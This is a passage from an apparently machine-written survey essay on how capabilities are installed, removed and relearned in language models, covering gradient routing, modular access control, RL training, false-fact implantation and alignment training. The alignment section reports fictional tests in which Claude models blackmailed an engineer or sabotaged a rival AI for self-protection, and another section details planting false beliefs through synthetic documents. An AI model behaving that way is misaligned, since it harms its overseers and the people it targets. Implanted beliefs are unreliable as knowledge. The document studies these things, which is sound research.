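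This experiment combined the mask with an L1 penalty on the code. Some such addition was probably necessary, because Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained on only half of the digits could still rebuild the other half well. Controlling which examples train a part therefore doesn't fully control what the part can do.

But this spread can be useful. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues directed what the model learned from the word "California" to a single number in each token's representation. That number also became linked to words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not directed those words there. They call this effect absorption, in which a part of the model that has started to specialise tends to learn related things too.

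### The cost of forced separation

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that a strict version of gradient routing can damage a model. They wanted to remove texts that a model had memorised while keeping what it had learned from them about general language. They trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. Training on the repeated stories updated only a set of "memory" units, and training on the others updated only the general units.

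The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended up clearly worse at predicting new stories, even with all its units switched on. Its general units had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memory units made the model even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the extra damage to co-adaptation. The mask kept the updates separate, but all the units were active on every story, so the general units and the memory units came to depend on each other's output. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 1 and the memory units happen to add 0.3. The general units learn to supply the other 0.7, so removing the memory units leaves the output too low.

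The paper's own design, after which it is named, divided the units in each feed-forward layer into general units (70%), which every story trained, and a pool (30%). Each story switched on its own fixed selection of about a third of the pool. Knowledge that helps with many stories builds up in the general units. The exact wording of one story tends to fade there because other stories keep overwriting it, but it can last in the units that few other stories use. The general units also learn to work with different selections, so they don't depend on any one of them.

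With the pool switched off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The separation is therefore incomplete, but it no longer reduces general performance. The method needs a consistent label for every copy of a text. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels but worked much less well with errors in half of them.

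### Removing biology from a small model

Later versions of gradient routing also stop the general part from depending on the removable one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call theirs selective gradient masking. It treats data in three ways, depending on how confident the label is:

| Data | While the model makes its prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
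| Clearly biology | Both parts are on | Biology part only |
| Clearly something else | The biology part is off | General part only |
| Uncertain | Both parts are on | Both parts |

Switching off the biology part for some of the general text trains the rest of the model to work without it. Shilov and colleagues also block updates at the weights. The 2024 method blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the network and still let some information through.

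In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. After training, they set this part to zero and compared the result with two models trained without the biology articles, one of which was also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

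At any given level of performance on general topics, the model with the part removed was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. An article on medicine can contain some biology, and a filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Gradient masking can let the model learn from the article while directing some of the biology to the removable part. But the model learned general topics more slowly, and Shilov and colleagues put the slowdown at 5% to 6% of the computation.

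To see how well the removal held up, they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology:

| How the model lost its biology | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Standard unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
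| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The masked model needed about seven times as much text to relearn biology as a model that had undergone standard unlearning, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge and left it in the weights. Some of the masked model's resistance could come from its being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less trained filtered model that was equally good at general topics, the two relearned biology at about the same rate towards the end. Even so, the masked model resisted relearning about as well as if it had never seen the biology articles. None of these methods prevents someone from teaching a model the subject again.

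### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per restricted subject to each feed-forward layer. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

GRAM separates the modules less strictly than the earlier methods. A text on virology always updates the virology module, and also updates the rest of the model with a set probability, which was 50% in the main experiment. This lets the shared part learn from all the data, but leaves the modules less isolated. For general text, the model sometimes switches on a random module, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.

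In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth the size of the shared feed-forward layer. They scored each result by how much of an ordinary model's training was needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training.

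On this measure, GRAM came close to separate models trained on filtered data, both for the subjects it kept and those it removed. GRAM needs no more computation than one ordinary model, while five filtered models need five times as much. Results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once each. General performance was slightly lower. In an earlier test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general topics, compared with 0.96 for filtering, and in a separate test with up to 20 modules it scored about 0.88.

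When Roland and colleagues retrained the models on a removed subject, the GRAM model resisted relearning it about as well as the model trained on filtered data, and much better than the model that had gone through unlearning. But they used only about half a million tokens, which represents someone with little data and is far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. They expect a more determined person to recover at least part of the ability from any of these models.

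Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM. But performance generally fell when they switched on several add-ons at once, while GRAM's modules worked together without loss. The researchers don't yet know why.

### Wrong labels and leaks

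Filtering depends on accurate labels. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it like any other text, and the knowledge can end up anywhere in the model. Gradient routing works better when labels are missing. In the example with two parts, if the biology part already supplies the missing 2 when an unlabelled biology text arrives, the output is already right, so the text changes nothing in the general part.

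Real networks behave somewhat like this. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering scored 0.85. Shilov and colleagues measured the leak more directly. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, aiming to keep Spanish in its removable part, and left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

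Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary is distinct from English, whereas biology shares most of its words with medicine and chemistry. These tests also hid labels at random, so the labelled examples were typical of the unlabelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language, and the model may be least likely to store what it learns from these in the intended part. The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier's labels, so it tests this problem better, though nobody knew how much biology the classifier had missed.

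Shilov and colleagues also found some direct evidence for absorption. With all the masks off, Spanish text produced much stronger updates in the removable part than English text did, but the general part received updates of similar size from both languages. The size of the updates alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and their direction probably matters too.

### A known place, but perhaps not the only one

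The leak is larger when the model had the knowledge before the module was added. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge out of the existing experts of trained models. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the router favoured most for hazardous text compared with general text. Hazardous text updated only the new experts and the router. At the same time, they trained the original experts on general text with the new ones switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts would fade.

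Removing the new experts from one model lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Removing the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge, but most of it was in the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues had to apply a standard unlearning method to bring the score down to 29.6%.

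They report that the removal lasts through further training much better than unlearning alone. In that model, the score rose to 55.0% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 82.0% for a model that had only undergone unlearning. The comparison isn't quite equal, because they put the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning, when those experts could absorb relevant updates, and removed them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version would have to fine-tune it without those experts, so this result doesn't show how well its restrictions would last.

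Installing a module gives people a known place to look and a part they can switch off. With gradient routing, they also know that clearly labelled examples could change only the weights they chose, unless they deliberately allowed more, as GRAM does. But the rest of the network may still have learned something similar from unlabelled texts, neighbouring subjects or general practice with language. To check, they have to compare the network with a model that never saw the subject, and even that model may be able to do part of the module's task.

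## How installed capabilities compare with learned ones

Gradient routing and compiled weights let people choose where in a model a capability goes. More often, developers further train a base model, one that has only been pretrained, on worked examples, documents or rewards without choosing which weights will change. Researchers can compare a capability installed this way with what the model had already learned by checking whether the model had the ability before, how far it generalizes beyond the training cases, and how well it survives more training.

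### Was the ability already there?

Developers usually improve a language model's mathematics through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a common version, each solution then gets a score:

(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

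Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one solution in a group of eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

This suggests that the training mostly strengthens solutions the model could already produce. Researchers test the idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

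1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, because 1 − 0.98^256 ≈ 0.994.

| Success rate per try | At least once in 8 tries | At least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 2% | 15% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

Raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 50% adds 48 points to pass@1 but less than one point to pass@256. A large gain in pass@256 has to come from problems the base model almost never solved.

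Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such gains in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures, and generally didn't find them. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. These are the results for one model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 problems that it trained on and 821 that it didn't:

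| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage can fall while the average score rises. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems, A and B, on 2% of its tries, and training raises the rate for A to 60% but lowers the rate for B to 0.05%. The average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 2% to 30%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries falls from 99% to 56%. Training also makes a model's output less varied, which explains some of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices more random to match the base model's variety, its coverage improved slightly but stayed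 lower.

The trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a problem set from an American school competition. The base model solved the same 19 and four others.

With so many tries, some of these successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues used that many tries for this test, so they removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. Five of the seven had at least one solution with valid reasoning, and one was unclear.

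The paper's standard for valid reasoning may have been generous. It prints two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one of them gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The coding results are better evidence, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests, and they showed the same pattern. In one batch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those.

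Yue and colleagues argue that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning. As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability of each token, so lower values mean more likely text. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more likely of the base model's own solutions.

This part of the argument is weak. The test covered only two problems, and a few unlikely choices can have little effect on an average. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 95% and the other ten a probability of 1%. The perplexity is 1.10, close to the 1.05 it would be if every token had a probability of 95%. Yet the chance that the base model makes all ten unlikely choices is one in 10^20.

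In contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of tries. So training after pretraining can extend what a model is able to solve, at least when it supplies solutions that the model would not have found.

### Longer training and new combinations

Reinforcement learning can create abilities. The Sokoban network learned to plan from random weights, with no base model to draw on. Yue and colleagues think language models are different because they have far more possible moves than a game player. Random exploration would almost never earn a reward, so training relies on the base model to produce something reasonable, which also keeps the trained model close to what the base model already does. They left open whether much longer training would overcome this limit.

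One obstacle is that unsolved problems give no signal. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its tries, 15% of groups of eight tries contain a right answer. If it succeeds on 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do. Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, which raises the share at a 2% success rate from 15% to 48%. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome this obstacle. Easier problems prepare the model for harder ones, so that it starts to occasionally solve problems it never could before. As proof, the paper reasonably requires that the trained model solve problems the base model failed, given the same large number of tries.

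*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new lines of reasoning out of smaller tasks the model can already do, and cites other studies in which pass@k rose substantially. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem about once in a million tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly all fail. If training on simpler problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time. Training has then made the problem practically solvable for the model, even though the model could already do each step.

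The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared the main explanations by intervening on a base model as it worked on hard competition problems. It attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If this holds for more than the one trained model it examined, both sides are partly right. The base model would supply most of each solution, and training would add a few rare choices that decide whether the solution works. Perplexity would be a poor way to detect those choices, as the example with ten unlikely tokens shows.

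The models that Yue and colleagues tested are also far weaker than current ones. OpenAI's results on hundreds of open mathematics problems show that a language model can now find proofs that nobody had written down. But OpenAI hasn't published the same test on the base model, so the results don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

In the training runs that Yue and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning seems to have mostly made existing solutions more likely. This does not establish a general limit, because whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities depends on how long training lasts, which problems it uses, and whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability.

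### How small the change inside a model can be

Comparing outputs can't show what later training does to the weights. It might build new machinery or slightly adjust what is there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a very small adjustment can be enough to install a fact. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights W and learns a separate correction made of two thin matrices:

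W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million weights. In the smallest possible correction, called rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 16,384 numbers. These experiments usually used rank 64, which adjusts about a million. Rank 1 worked much worse than rank 64 after one pass through the training documents, but after ten passes rank 1 also installed the facts well.

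A rank-1 correction to a weight matrix responds to one direction in the incoming activity and adds to one direction in the outgoing activity. It can change almost every weight in the matrix a little, so a fact installed this way needn't have its own units. Someone searching for a small set of units might miss it.

A small change can install a fact that the model didn't already have. One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, while the original model put the temperature at 350°F. The model already had representations of cakes, ovens and temperatures, so the change only had to connect them differently. A skill that needs a new procedure might take a larger change.

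### Does the capability reach beyond the training cases?

False facts are useful for studying reach because researchers choose most of them to contradict what the model has learned, so they know the facts weren't there before. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 of them, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They compared three methods:

- With prompting, they used the most convincing of 20 prompts that Claude had written for each fact.
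- With direct editing, a program called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that short statements about the subject had new endings.
- With synthetic documents, the model trained on 40,000 texts from a world in which the fact is true, such as news articles, papers and textbooks. These came to about 20 million tokens, and the researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

Some tasks depended on a fact without mentioning it, to test how widely it affected the model's answers. For the false fact about cake, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The fact implied hotter ovens, which should wear out sooner, so it ought to affect the budget as well.

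They then challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, it had to find the mistakes in a text that agreed with the false fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns.

| Method | Distant inferences | Challenges | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually followed the false fact | Often gave way | Usually classed the false fact as true |
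| Direct editing | Usually failed | Failed | Poor result |
| Synthetic documents | Usually followed the false fact | Held for most facts | Usually classed the false fact as true |

Another language model judged the answers, and Slocum and colleagues left out any that were ambiguous, so the results cover only answers that clearly took one side. In a separate experiment on a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning barely affected facts installed with documents.

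The truth probe was a classifier trained on 200 ordinary questions to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, left another 20 alone, then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested whether it could classify the remaining one.

This probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So most installed facts could still be distinguished from learned ones, even when the model's answers showed no difference between them. The difference the probe detected may partly reflect style, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The inclusion of true implanted facts makes this explanation less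 likely but doesn't rule it out.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety greatly improved distant inferences but made little difference to direct questions. A model that trains on many paraphrases of one account can learn to repeat it without learning what follows from it.

### Why some facts stayed brittle

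The documents worked worst for facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model given this false law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on a false fact was more likely to succeed if the original model already gave that fact a higher probability. They measured this before training, as the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests (r² near 0.6).

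This is likely because basic facts have many consequences, and the training documents can cover only some of them. Under the real law of gravity, a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5. Under an inverse-cube law with circular orbits, it would be proportional to the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year should last about 12 Earth years under the real law and 27 under the false one.

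The 12-year figure probably appears many times in a model's pretraining data. Unless the new documents also change that figure, the tides, the Moon's orbit and much else, the model still has plenty of information that contradicts the false law. Changing the temperature for baking a cake affects far fewer other facts. This explanation also fits the finding that repeating a smaller set of documents worked for plausible facts but not for the least plausible ones. For one of these, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

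### How far alignment training reaches

Developers also use later training to install behaviour, such as honesty or respect for human oversight. This is harder than installing a fact because nobody can list all the situations in which the behaviour will matter.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, a model with a strong goal found that it could protect itself or the goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competing AI. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of test. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples:

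| Added training examples | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasons for behaving well | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with better reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

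The advice examples resembled the test much less than the others did, but they achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on them also did best in a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

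Kutasov and colleagues think it helps to teach a model why an action is right. The fall from 15% to 3% supports this, because both sets of examples used the same kind of dilemma and showed a model behaving well. The quality of the advice examples also mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. That step could have improved the answers in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

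In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts didn't show the model how to act in the test. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the texts changed how the model predicts an AI will behave, which it had learned partly from science fiction.

A model's earlier training can also change the effect of fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them identical alignment training. Two models could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. A set of good examples is usually compatible with more than one principle, so developers can't predict a model's values from the examples alone.

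In another success, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The best methods also reduced the failures in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment deserves weight because Anthropic has seen more failed attempts than it has published. The successful attempts don't contradict it, because they targeted failures that researchers had already identified and could measure.

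Learned capabilities can also have limited reach. The Sokoban network learned to plan without being designed to, but its planning failed on long routes until researchers strengthened some of its filters. Reinforcement learning in mathematics had a similar problem. Between steps 150 and 450, the model in the first experiment gained 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones. In all these cases, the range of problems an ability worked on depended heavily on what the training had exercised.

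### Does it last?

A model may lack an ability because it never learned it, because later training suppressed it, or because someone removed the part that held it. All three kinds of model can fail the same test, but they can differ in how quickly they learn the ability when retrained. In the Wikipedia experiment with gradient routing, models that had undergone standard unlearning relearned biology much faster than models that were never trained on the biology articles or models from which the part trained on those articles had been removed.

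A simple calculation shows why suppression is easier to reverse. Suppose the output is y = g × s, where s is the result of a long calculation that the model has learned and g is a single weight that passes it on. The right output is 1 and the loss is ½(y − 1)². Then:

- the gradient for g is (y − 1) × s
- the gradient for s is (y − 1) × g

If unlearning has set g to 0 and left s at 1, the output is 0 and the gradient for g is −1, so the first steps of retraining quickly restore the ability. If the model never learned the calculation, g and s might both be 0.01. The output is then almost 0, but both gradients are about −0.01, a hundredth of the size, and training still has to find good values for all the weights that produce s.

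The method of retraining matters too. Training on worked solutions can teach a model an ability whether or not it once had it, but training with only a program that checks answers has to wait for the model to get one right. If suppression has lowered the success rate to 0.1%, about one in 125 groups of eight tries will contain a right answer, compared with one in 125,000 if the model never learned the skill and succeeds once in a million tries.

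| Why the ability is missing | What the weights may still contain | How quickly it is likely to return |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned it | Related knowledge | Slowly, much as in first learning |
| Later training suppressed it | Most of the original mechanism | Quickly |
| Someone removed the part that held it | Any copies that formed elsewhere | Slowly if there are few copies, quickly if there are many |

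When people add a removable part late, copies of the knowledge it is meant to hold are likely to remain elsewhere in the model. For example, when researchers tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts after pretraining, most of it stayed in the old experts.

Training can also suppress an ability by accident. The trained model may still be able to solve the four AIME problems that only the base model solved, but too rarely to succeed in 1,024 tries. Briefly retraining it on similar problems would help to test this. If it regained the ability much faster than it learned a comparable new skill, the mechanism was probably still there.

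There is less evidence on whether installed abilities survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefits of the documents persisted. But the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Long training on unrelated tasks, or on examples of the opposite behaviour, would be a harder test.

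Slocum and colleagues challenged implanted facts in conversation, but this doesn't settle the question either, because arguing with a model leaves its weights unchanged. Most of their false facts began to take hold after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on a similar number of documents that state the truth might reverse the effect, and perhaps fewer would be enough if the original knowledge is still in the weights.

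Some installed facts are easy to remove. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged, so developers who keep the correction BA separate can delete it and get back exactly the model they started with. They can't do this with something the model learned in pretraining, which has no separate correction to delete.

### Origin or method?

Many of these differences depend much more on how people installed a capability than on the fact that they did so on purpose. For example, teachers install reading deliberately, but they don't choose where in the brain it goes, and researchers had to discover the reading area just as they would an emergent module. Ordinary fine-tuning also installs a capability without anyone choosing where in the model it goes.

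| Difference | Learned without a plan | Installed | What it depends on | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known location | Researchers have to search for it | Known for compiled weights and mostly known for reserved parts; usually unknown after ordinary fine-tuning | Method | Strong |
| Reach | Often broad after varied training, but with limits | Narrow after uniform examples; wider after varied documents or examples with good reasons | Mainly the variety and quality of the data | Good for facts, mixed for alignment |
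| Durability | Often survives suppression and returns quickly with retraining | Plausible facts survive argument; some alignment gains survive further training | Method, and conflict with earlier learning | Good for the weakness of suppression, thin for installed abilities |
| Predictability | Hard to tell in advance which parts will form, or when | People choose the target, but the effect also depends on what the model learned before | Both origin and method | Moderate |
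| Ease of removal | Hard, because other abilities may share the same parts | Exact for a separate correction, partial for many reserved parts, hard after ordinary fine-tuning | Method | Strong for separate corrections, moderate for the rest |
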